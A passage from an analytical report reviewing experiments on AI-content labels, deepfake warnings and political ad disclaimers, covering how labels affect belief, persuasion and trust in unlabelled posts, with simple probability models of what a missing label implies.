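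Other work on news fits this account. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which readers found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". If the loss of credibility comes from a mistaken assumption about how much AI did, more precise labels should reduce it.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures of how a newsroom had used AI lowered readers' trust, but one-line disclosures did not. A detailed disclosure may correct some readers' exaggerated assumptions about the use of AI, while drawing other readers' attention to something they would have ignored.

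Most of these experiments used volunteers from online panels, whose attitudes to technology may be unusual. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, avoided this problem by using a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. A closing line that credited the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the scale's range. Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect.

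Wang and colleagues also gave half the sample a short introduction to generative AI before the article, including the fact that it increasingly writes news. This reduced the penalty, though they had expected it to increase. One possible reason is that AI authorship seems less alarming once people know it is common. If so, the penalty could shrink as AI-written text becomes familiar, and estimates from 2023 and 2024 may already be too high.

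### When a label improves discernment

Even a label that people apply indiscriminately can improve discernment, provided that it appears on the right posts. Suppose that a label lowers belief by the same amount, *e*, in every post that carries it, and has no effect on other posts. Let *f* be the share of false posts with a label and *t* the share of true posts with one. Average belief in false posts then falls by *e* × *f* and average belief in true posts by *e* × *t*, so discernment changes by:

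*e* × (*f* − *t*)

If the label lowers belief by 4 percentage points and appears on 50% of false posts and 20% of true ones, discernment rises by 1.2 points. If deceptive actors avoid labels, so that only 10% of false posts have one while 30% of true posts do, discernment falls by 0.8 points.

In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, half of the true posts and half of the false ones had AI-made images. Correct labels therefore marked the same share of each (*f* = *t*), so a label that people treat as a general mark against a post could not have helped them tell true posts from false ones. The survey shows how people use labels, but the result could be better or worse in a real feed with a different mix of posts.

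On most feeds, most true posts involve no AI, which keeps *t* low, so labels could help even if only a modest share of false posts carried them. Labels are less likely to help among posts that do use AI, because honest creators declare it and deceptive ones probably don't. They are also less likely to help on subjects where most deception uses old footage or misleading captions, which AI labels don't cover.

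A harm-based label avoids most of this difficulty because somebody has checked the item, so *f* should be far higher than *t*. It also has a larger effect on each post. In Altay and Gilardi's study, "False" lowered ratings three and a half times as much as "AI-generated" did.

In one recent experiment, a process-based label seems to have raised discernment by itself. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate short, scholarly-sounding texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without a label, participants gave true texts 5.78 and false ones 6.28, a discernment (true minus false) of −0.50. With a "Made with AI" banner, they gave true texts 6.70 and false ones 5.04, a discernment of +1.66.

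But the labelled and unlabelled texts covered different topics. Without the banner, the true text was about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk and matcha tea. With the banner, it was the other way round. Suppose participants found the quantum texts less believable in general, and rated true texts slightly above false ones on every topic. They would have produced the same four averages even if the banner had no effect. The experiment therefore can't show that the label helped.

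### The defence of process-based labels

Defenders of process-based labels can object that this criticism judges the labels by a goal they were not designed to meet. In their view, a label succeeds if viewers learn from it that AI made an image, even if they then draw the wrong conclusion about whether the caption is true.

By that standard, the labels do fairly well. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the "AI-Generated" label as more helpful than "False" or "Misleading" for understanding how the content was made, by 0.38 and 0.65 SD. About three-quarters of the participants who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey also wanted them on real platforms.

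Some of the drop in belief in true posts may be reasonable. A realistic image serves as evidence that something happened, so a viewer who learns that AI made it should be less sure of the claim unless there is other support for it. If a town's press office used an AI-generated video of the mayor to deliver a real warning about the water, a resident who read the label and checked the town's website before believing the video would be acting sensibly. The drop would be a mistake only if the label made viewers believe the claim less than they should from the caption alone. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not test captions without images, so their results cannot show whether that happened.

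This argument is weaker for text, which states a claim in words and offers no apparent recording as evidence. A reader might still reasonably care whether a person had checked an article, but the readers in Altay and Gilardi's study assumed that nobody had, which is often wrong. They also gave lower ratings to human-written headlines that were mislabelled as AI-generated.

The defence also does little for the laws' stated purpose of reducing deception, which labels can do only by changing what people believe. Viewers do treat labels as information about truth. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said on average that every label, including the plain "AI-Generated" one, helped them at least somewhat to understand whether the content was true. Platforms could explain that the label describes only the content's origin, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend, but these experiments did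 not test whether viewers would then stop using it to judge truth.

Telling people what supports a claim would address truth more directly. Zhang and colleagues also tested a panel that showed how many of a text's claims had been verified, and discernment reached +4.15 with it. However, the topics were again unevenly matched, and the researchers had set the panel to be right every time. When they audited an automatic version on 200 AI-written answers, it scored 0.535 at separating false answers from true ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

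## Does a label make a message less persuasive?

The experiments so far measured belief, but deceptive publishers often also want to change attitudes, for example by turning people against a candidate or winning support for a policy. A message's persuasive effect is the change in attitude it causes, and a label can lower belief in a message without reducing that effect.

How much a label should matter depends on how the message persuades. A leaflet might argue that a town should replace its water pipes because they are eighty years old and similar pipes have burst elsewhere. Readers can weigh those reasons without knowing who wrote them, so learning that AI wrote the leaflet gives them little cause to reject its conclusion. The mayor clip gives no reasons and persuades only as evidence that the mayor gave the warning, so a viewer who accepts the label should return to their earlier view.

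The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because arguments also depend partly on trust. Most readers would take the age of the pipes on trust, and an invented figure persuades only people who think it is real. But they can't tell from an AI label whether the figure is invented, so labels should weaken arguments only a little and fake recordings a lot. The evidence supports the first prediction fairly well and the second only partly.

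### Written arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested written arguments on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They had GPT-4o write four messages of about 100 words each, arguing that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs undermines safety controls, that colleges should pay their athletes, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. Most cited statistics and all quoted an expert, and the team corrected factual errors by hand. They chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages would have a good chance of changing minds.

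Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of the four positions, read the message, and rated their agreement again. One group learned that the message came from an expert AI model trained in US policy, another learned that it came from a human policy expert, and a third learned nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average: 9.44 with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjustment for topic and initial views, the rise with the AI label was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate participants thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

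Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% passed a check on whether they accepted it, so they had not simply ignored it. However, participants could also pass by saying they hadn't wondered who wrote the message.

The study could have missed a small effect, because Gallegos and colleagues designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. The confidence intervals are consistent with the AI label reducing the message's persuasive effect by up to about 1.7 points (nearly a fifth) compared with no label, and by up to 2.9 points (just over a quarter) compared with the human label. Older participants were persuaded less by messages labelled as AI-written than by those labelled as human-written, by 3.13 points, but this difference was only just significant after correction for the number of subgroups tested.

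The comparison with unlabelled text is more relevant to policy, because human-written text will carry no label under most of the new laws. However, 31% of the unlabelled group already thought AI had written their message, so a label would have given them less new information.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about deception. The label called the model an expert, which may have offset the kind of distrust that readers in Altay and Gilardi's study showed towards a bare "AI-generated" label. The messages were also accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether a label protects people from an argument built on invented facts.

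Wang and colleagues used a less flattering label, which credited the article on universal basic income to ChatGPT. The label made readers see the article as less accurate and lowered their interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy fell by only 0.022 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.616). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.09 points, so the true fall is unlikely to exceed about 0.11 points.

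This is weaker evidence about persuasion than it appears, because everyone in the survey read a version of the article and nobody rated the policy beforehand. The results therefore do not show how much the article changed people's minds. If it changed no minds, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy reflects stable political views that a single article rarely shifts. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is more informative because its messages clearly persuaded people.

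### Why some studies find a penalty

Other experiments have found that people respond worse to arguments credited to AI. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey since updated to cover work up to October 2025, describe several:

- Teigen and colleagues found that people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI than when it credited the same arguments to a human, especially a human expert.
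- Karinshak and colleagues found that people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI than when it named a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
- Palmer and Spirling found a slight drop in readers' preference for political arguments when they learned that an algorithm had written them.
- Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on AI-written legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know which was which.

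The choice of topic does not explain why these results differ from Gallegos and colleagues' finding, since there are political arguments on both sides.

The choice of comparison explains some of the difference in results. Several of these experiments compared an AI label with a human one, so the gap may arise because the human label makes a message more persuasive. Zhang and Gosline found that revealing who had made advertisements raised the ratings of the human-made ones. A law that requires labels only on AI-made text would not have this effect. But the comparison can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also compared AI with a human expert and found no reliable gap.

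The results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different outcomes. Teigen and colleagues asked people to judge the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds about the policy. Someone who dislikes AI can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion. In a single experiment, Böhm and colleagues, also in the survey by Noels and colleagues, found that revealing AI authorship made people rate the source as less competent but did not change their intention to use or share the advice. Wang and colleagues found a similar split between accuracy and support. In both cases the same people reacted to the same label, so a difference in topic or comparison cannot explain the split.

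The legal advice finding is harder to explain this way, because willingness to act on it is closer to persuasion than a quality rating is. But most people cannot check legal advice themselves and must rely on the adviser's competence, so a label can reasonably change how much weight they give the advice, as it can for a recording.

A label's effect may also depend on the style of the writing. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels do little to weaken logical, fact-based text because readers find it credible whoever wrote it, and they expect labels to do more to weaken AI-written appeals that sound personal. If they are right, labels will have the least effect on the style in which AI is most persuasive. Noels and colleagues cite a large experiment in which telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than seven other strategies, including storytelling.

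### Fake recordings that viewers know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the second prediction in three experiments. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The team made a real version with an actor, a deepfake with another actor's face swapped in, and a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

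Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. Afterwards they rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. They also explained their answers in their own words.

The second experiment, with 275 participants, gives the fullest comparison.

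| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Thought Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | General | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession drowned out | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control when shown without a warning, and by 0.91 when shown with the specific warning. The warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect, whereas a label on text could have removed at most a fifth, based on Gallegos and colleagues' data. The three-fifths estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people, but the difference is in the direction expected from the distinction between argument and evidence.

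The warning should have removed the whole effect, but some of it remained, and the same happened in the other experiments. In the first, 175 people saw either the deepfake with the specific warning or the control. The average guilt rating was 0.87 for those who saw the deepfake and −0.40 for those who saw the control. The third experiment used a different story and a fully AI-generated video, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Among British participants who had read the warning, 56% still concluded from the video that the influencer had eaten meat.

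These people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third, 15 of 30 did.

This check is weaker than it sounds, because the team included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake can reasonably still give it some weight. The participants also knew nothing else about Carter, who was invented for the experiment. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whose on-screen confession is enough to establish guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out, though nothing in the written answers suggested this confusion.

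Two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, reduce some of these doubts. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave everyone a written briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver, while the control group read only the briefing. Several unrelated questions about the case helped to hide the study's purpose.

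Again, the warning lowered guilt ratings, but people who read it still rated Whittaker as more guilty than the control group did. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The warning said the content was "likely to be false", which left participants some room to believe it.

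Spearing and colleagues explain the remaining influence with a theory from research on corrections. People who learn about an event build a mental model of what happened. The briefing didn't identify the driver, and the deepfake filled that gap. The warning discredited the deepfake's answer without offering another. An incomplete story is uncomfortable, so people go on using the discredited answer until they have a better one. The theory predicts that a warning would work better if it came with another explanation, such as evidence against a different driver, but neither team tested this.

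A second possible reason is that people rely more on what they see in a video than on a warning about it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 28 people who had read the specific warning agreed that the video was fake. Asked to explain why, 20 of them mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 12 mentioned the warning. If viewers look for flaws to confirm a warning, warnings may become less effective as deepfakes improve.

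Deepfakes may also affect viewers who know or suspect they are fake. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), says that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative emotions even in viewers who recognise the footage as synthetic. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

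### Disclaimers on political advertisements

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had passed laws on AI in political advertising, according to the law-firm alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Many of these laws require a disclaimer. An ad usually promotes a known candidate, so a disclaimer could weaken the ad's claim, hurt the candidate who made it, or both.

A team led by Scott Brennen at New York University showed about a thousand people advertisements for invented candidates in county elections. Some carried Michigan's required disclaimer, which says the video has been manipulated and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. Others carried Florida's, which says generative AI made all or part of the video, and the rest had no disclaimer.

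In an interview for Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said that viewers gave lower ratings to candidates whose advertisements carried an AI disclaimer. The effects were small, partly because many viewers did not notice the disclaimer. Ratings fell when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party. Ratings of the other party's candidates were already so low that they had little room to fall. Participants were also more willing to report an advertisement with a disclaimer to the platform, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

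The attack advertisements are the most relevant to deception. With a disclaimer, ratings of the attacker fell significantly, but ratings of the candidate under attack did not change. Viewers who discounted the attack should have thought better of its target, so this result suggests that the disclaimer lowered opinions of the attacker without reducing the attack's effect on its target. However, every participant saw an advertisement, so the experiment does not show how much harm the attack did, and there may have been none for the disclaimer to reverse.

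A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants comes closer to measuring the effect on the message. The foundation made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of the message dropped sharply when the AI disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Viewers also paid closer attention after that. The disclaimer reduced trust when it was in large type, and many viewers missed it when it was in small type.

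The consultants' association has an interest in lighter disclaimer rules, and a dip in approval during an advertisement may not last until election day. Still, a drop in approval for the version without AI must come from the disclaimer itself, since viewers had no AI-made flaws to notice. An honest campaign that uses AI to clean up a soundtrack could lose about as much approval as one that invents a speech.

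The penalty for sponsors is probably too small to deter deception. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. Participants disliked deceptive uses of AI, but parties that used AI this way suffered no significant loss of favourability among supporters, opponents or independents. Brennen's candidates were fictional, so a disclaimer was one of the few things viewers knew about them, whereas opinions of a national party rest on much more. The penalty may therefore fall mainly on little-known candidates, and an anonymous deceiver has no reputation to lose.

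### Which deceptions a label can blunt

A label should help most when a fake recording is the main reason to believe a claim, especially if the recording relies on the authority of someone people trust. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the warning reduced guilt ratings much more when the supposed witness was a respected doctor than when she had fraud convictions. The mayor clip is a similar case, because residents would believe it on the mayor's authority.

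Even so, labels on social media will probably do less than these warnings did. Spearing and colleagues showed an explicit warning that the content was probably false, alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. A small "AI-generated" tag beneath a playing video is easier to miss and gives viewers less information. If the theory about gaps is right, the town could improve on the label by publishing its latest water test results, which would give residents an answer to replace the false one.

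Labels are less likely to protect a person's reputation. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, participants who watched the deepfake with a warning rated Carter's unsuitability for public office at 1.45 on the same seven-point scale, compared with 0.13 in the control group. A smear can succeed by leaving viewers with a vague sense that somebody is dishonest, even if they don't believe any particular claim.

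AI provenance labels can do very little against misleading written arguments. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Timm and colleagues in which AI debaters used made-up but plausible statistics and changed more minds than ordinary human arguments did. An AI label on such a debater's text would be accurate, but identical to the label on Gallegos and colleagues' fact-checked messages. Readers need someone to check the statistics, which is what a harm-based label is for.

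Written testimony may be an exception. Suppose someone uses AI to write a hundred posts in which fictitious residents describe falling ill after drinking the town's water. The posts persuade because readers think a hundred people had these experiences, and a label on each post would weaken that belief. Gallegos and colleagues also expected labels to reduce persuasiveness more for personal, human-sounding messages, but their experiment didn't include any.

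## What do people conclude when there is no label?

Most posts in a feed carry no label, including many made with AI. If the mayor clip reached a resident without a label, the resident might judge it as they would have before labels existed. But a resident who had just scrolled past three posts marked "AI-generated" might reason that the platform labels AI-generated posts, so the clip must be real.

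People may see unlabelled content as more authentic because other content carries an AI label. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* called this possibility an "implied un-manipulated effect", and researchers now usually call it the implied authenticity effect. If the effect is large, honest creators who label their AI content make it easier for deceptive actors to pass off unlabelled AI content as authentic.

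### Warnings on some headlines and not others

The idea comes from research on fact-checking. Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on false news stories in December 2016, but fact-checkers could examine only a small share of what people posted. They might have checked an untagged story and found it accurate, or they might never have looked at it. A reader who can't tell which should allow for both possibilities, and so believe the story a little more than if Facebook tagged nothing.

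The more headlines a reader thinks fact-checkers examine, the more reason the reader has to believe an untagged one. Suppose that half of 100 headlines are false and that fact-checkers never make mistakes. If they check 20 headlines at random, they tag about 10 false ones, and 50 of the remaining 90 (56%) are true. If they check 75, about 80% of the untagged headlines are true.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) developed a general version of this argument in *The Implied Truth Effect* and then tested it. In the summer of 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the tags lowered ratings of the headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised ratings of the others by 0.011. This rise in belief in untagged headlines,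 called the implied truth effect, was similar for true and false ones.

In their second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people who sometimes share political content which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was now a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, and it appeared on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true ones.

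| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

Using only "FALSE" stamps made people more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. Participants' own explanations fit this pattern. Of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both kinds.

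Within the experiment, people had good reason to infer that unstamped headlines were more likely to be true. The instructions said that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. When the only stamps were "FALSE", 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. People go wrong if they reason the same way on a platform where fact-checkers examine hardly anything.

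The effect has not appeared reliably elsewhere. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 2,994 Americans in May 2017. Participants saw six false headlines and three true ones, and in some groups four of the false headlines carried a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag. The tags had no measurable effect on belief in the untagged headlines. But this is only weak evidence against the effect. The estimated rises in belief for untagged false headlines were 0.02 and 0.04 points on a four-point scale, close to the equivalent of about 0.03 points that Pennycook and colleagues found. Clayton and colleagues say that their experiment was not precise enough to detect an effect that small.

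### AI labels on some images and not others

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels on images have the same side effect. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in Instagram's format, most of them political. Six contained authentic photographs from news outlets. The other six contained images that someone had made or altered, nearly always with AI, and that had circulated on social media. One falsely showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

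A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, carried a label. One group's label read "AI-generated", and the other's read "Misleading", with a line explaining that the post contained AI-made media. For each post, participants said whether the pictured event had really happened, and the team converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

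Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations (SD). The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 SD (p = 0.013), about a fifth the size of the drop for labelled images.

The average rise of 0.019 combines authentic photographs with unlabelled AI images. Labels have helped people if they become surer that a genuine news photograph shows a real event, but have helped whoever made the fake if people become surer that Tyson held the flag. The rise was 0.024 for authentic photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not.

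The data do not establish that labels increase trust in real photographs but not in unlabelled fakes. The gap between the two figures was not statistically significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their study was too small to settle the question. The true rise for unlabelled fakes could be zero or as large as the rise for photographs.

Their participants may also be unusual. Their average age was 31, only 20 of the 877 were 55 or older, and they rated their own internet skills at an average of 4.3 out of 5. Older and less experienced users might draw different conclusions from a missing label, but this sample can't show whether they do.

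The table puts the results for belief on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Experiment | Label | Change for labelled items | Change for unlabelled items | 95% confidence interval for unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, true and false headlines | "Disputed" | −0.032 | +0.011 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Clayton and colleagues, false headlines | "Disputed" | −0.08 | +0.007 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
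| Clayton and colleagues, false headlines | "Rated false" | −0.11 | +0.013 | −0.02 to 0.05 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, authentic and AI images | "AI-generated" or "Misleading" | −0.09 | +0.019 | 0.006 to 0.031 |

The estimates for unlabelled items are all small and fairly close together, while the direct effects vary by a factor of more than three. The ratio of one third in the first experiment on headlines therefore can't be generalised to other labels. A stronger label may not have a proportionally stronger effect on unlabelled items.

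Two larger studies had somewhat different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI-made content had labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. This is the best evidence that the effect is real, because the sample was more than twelve times the size of the German one.

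*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found only limited evidence that people who had already seen labelled AI-made images were more likely to think a human had made the unlabelled ones. The total effect was close to zero. This is compatible with the German result, because Pawelczyk and colleagues also found little effect for unlabelled AI images. If there is a consistent pattern, it is that partial labelling adds some trust in unlabelled content as a whole but not much in unlabelled fakes.

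Even when an image is genuine, extra trust in it can mislead people about what it proves. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, correctly labelling AI images made people more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. People could correctly infer from the missing label that a human had made the picture, but they were wrong if they took it as support for the caption. The same mistake would make people more likely to believe the ten-year-old recording of the mayor when it is reposted as today's news.

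### What a missing label should tell a viewer

A viewer who knew how common AI-made posts were, and how many of them carried labels, could work out exactly how much to trust an unlabelled post. Let *a* be the share of posts that AI made and *c* the coverage. Assume for simplicity that no genuine post carries an AI label by mistake. The unlabelled AI-made posts are then a share *a*(1 − *c*) of everything in the feed, and all unlabelled posts together are a share 1 − *ac*. The probability that an unlabelled post is AI-made is therefore:

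*a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*)

Suppose AI made 300 of the 1,000 posts in a feed. If 33% of the AI-made posts are labelled, the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found among deepfakes from their risk keywords, 99 carry a label and 201 don't. AI therefore made 22% of the feed's 901 unlabelled posts. If 90% of the AI-made posts were labelled, AI would have made only 30 of the 730 unlabelled posts, or 4%.

Some extra trust in unlabelled posts is reasonable, because the chance that a post is AI-made falls from 30% to 22% when it has no label. But viewers trust these posts too much if they overestimate how many AI-made posts are labelled. A viewer who assumes that 90% are labelled, when the true share is 33%, will put the chance at 4%, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

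Unlike real viewers, that viewer knew that AI had made 30% of the posts. Viewers who judge how common AI is by the labels they see will make a bigger mistake. In the same feed, about 10% of posts carry a label. Someone who believes that 90% of AI-made posts are labelled will conclude that AI made only about 11% of the feed and only about 1% of the unlabelled posts.

There is little direct evidence on how complete people assume labelling is. The 38.3% who thought that fact-checkers had verified unstamped headlines were answering about an experiment in which most headlines had been checked. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, most of the people who saw perfectly labelled posts thought that some labels were missing, so many users evidently don't expect labels to be complete. This could be one reason the measured effects are so small. If people learn that the law now requires labels on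 AI-made content, their expectations might rise faster than the share of content that is actually labelled.

### A missing label and deception

The calculation so far concerns whether AI made a post, which is a separate question from whether the post is deceptive. A missing label can be a sign of deception.

Let *d* be the share of all posts that are deceptive, *p* the share of deceptive posts that carry a label, and *q* the share of all posts that do. Among unlabelled posts, the deceptive share is:

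*d*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

This is larger than *d* whenever *p* is smaller than *q*. So if deceptive posts carry labels less often than posts in general, they make up a larger share of the unlabelled posts than of the whole feed.

In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, deceptive actors used AI to make 100, of which 10 are labelled. Another 200 are harmless AI-made posts, of which 120 are labelled. The remaining 700 involve no AI and have no label. Of the 870 unlabelled posts, 90 are deceptive, so seeing no label should raise a viewer's estimate of the chance that a post is deceptive from 10% to 10.3%.

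A missing label is therefore evidence that a post was not made by AI, but also very slight evidence that it is deceptive. AI made 30% of all posts in the feed but only about 20% of the unlabelled ones (170 of 870). Someone who sees no label can correctly conclude that a post is less likely to be AI-made, but would be wrong to infer that it is less likely to deceive them.

A rise from 10% to 10.3% is too small to matter to anyone scrolling through a feed, and in some feeds the share falls instead. *q* is usually low because the comparison is with all posts, including the genuine ones that rightly have no AI label. If only 30% of the harmless AI-made posts carried a label, *q* would be 7%, and the deceptive share of unlabelled posts would fall to 9.7%. In this feed, more than 45% of harmless AI-made posts must be labelled before a missing label becomes a sign of deception. Deception that uses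 no AI raises the deceptive share of unlabelled posts, because it adds deceptive posts that never get a label.

A missing label is much more informative when the viewer can tell by other means that AI made the post. In the original example, 100 of the 300 AI-made posts (33%) were deceptive, but among the 170 AI-made posts without a label, 90 (53%) were. A resident who noticed that the mayor's lips were slightly out of sync with the words and saw no AI label would have good reason to be suspicious. However, this helps only viewers who can already recognise AI-made posts, and who therefore need labels least.

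### Do labels make people distrust everything?

Some researchers worry about the opposite reaction. Seeing labels could remind people that fakes are everywhere and make them doubt genuine content too.

General warnings can make people doubt authentic content as well as false content. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, some participants first read a general message about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and in true ones by 0.12, so it made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning about deepfakes weakened the influence of a real video as well as a fake one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe similar results from other teams, including a study by Hoes and colleagues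 in which three measures against misinformation all made people more suspicious of authentic information.

A general warning doesn't identify which items may be false, so people can only become warier of everything, whereas a provenance label marks particular posts. In Clayton and colleagues' data, the general warning reduced belief in true headlines among people who saw no tags, but not among people who also saw "Rated false" tags on specific headlines. The tags may have focused people's suspicion on the headlines that carried them.

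Labels might still cause some general distrust that is hidden by the extra trust in unlabelled posts. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, seeing labelled AI images led people to infer that unlabelled ones were authentic but also made them more sceptical overall, and that the two reactions roughly cancelled out. The total effect is the firmer finding because random assignment supports it directly. Dividing that effect between the two reactions usually requires further assumptions about how one attitude causes another.

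The formula for a rational viewer shows how the same label could produce both reactions. Imagine a user who thinks that AI makes 10% of posts, then raises this estimate to 30% after seeing many labels. If the user thinks that labels cover 33% of AI-made posts, an unlabelled post now has a 22% chance of being AI-made, more than double the original 10%, so the user should trust it less than before. If the user thinks that labels cover 90%, the chance is 4%, so the user should trust it more. Labels could therefore make people warier of unlabelled posts if they were surprised by how much AI content they saw, and less wary if they already expected that much.

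There is strong evidence that vague warnings make people more distrustful in general, but only weak evidence that labels on specific posts do. In the experiments with AI labels described here, trust in unlabelled content rose slightly or stayed about the same. However, all of these experiments measured reactions within a short survey, and people's sense of how common AI content is may take months of scrolling to change.

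### Would labels on authentic content help?

The "TRUE" stamps in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment suggest that platforms could label authentic content as well as AI-made content. A post with neither label would then have an unknown origin, and people would have less reason to assume that it was genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing labels such as "Human-made" or "Verified", although their own experiment did not include any. Content Credentials could supply the evidence for such labels, since a camera that supports the standard can sign a photograph when someone takes it.

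The remedy depends on how many genuine posts get the new label. Let *v* be that share. A post with neither label is then AI-made with probability:

*a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)]

With AI making 30% of posts and 33% coverage, the results are:

- If no genuine posts carry an authenticity label, the probability is 22%, as before.
- If 33% do, matching the coverage of AI labels, it is 30%, so the missing labels tell the viewer nothing either way.
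- If 75% do, it is 53%, and an unmarked post is more likely to be AI-made than not.

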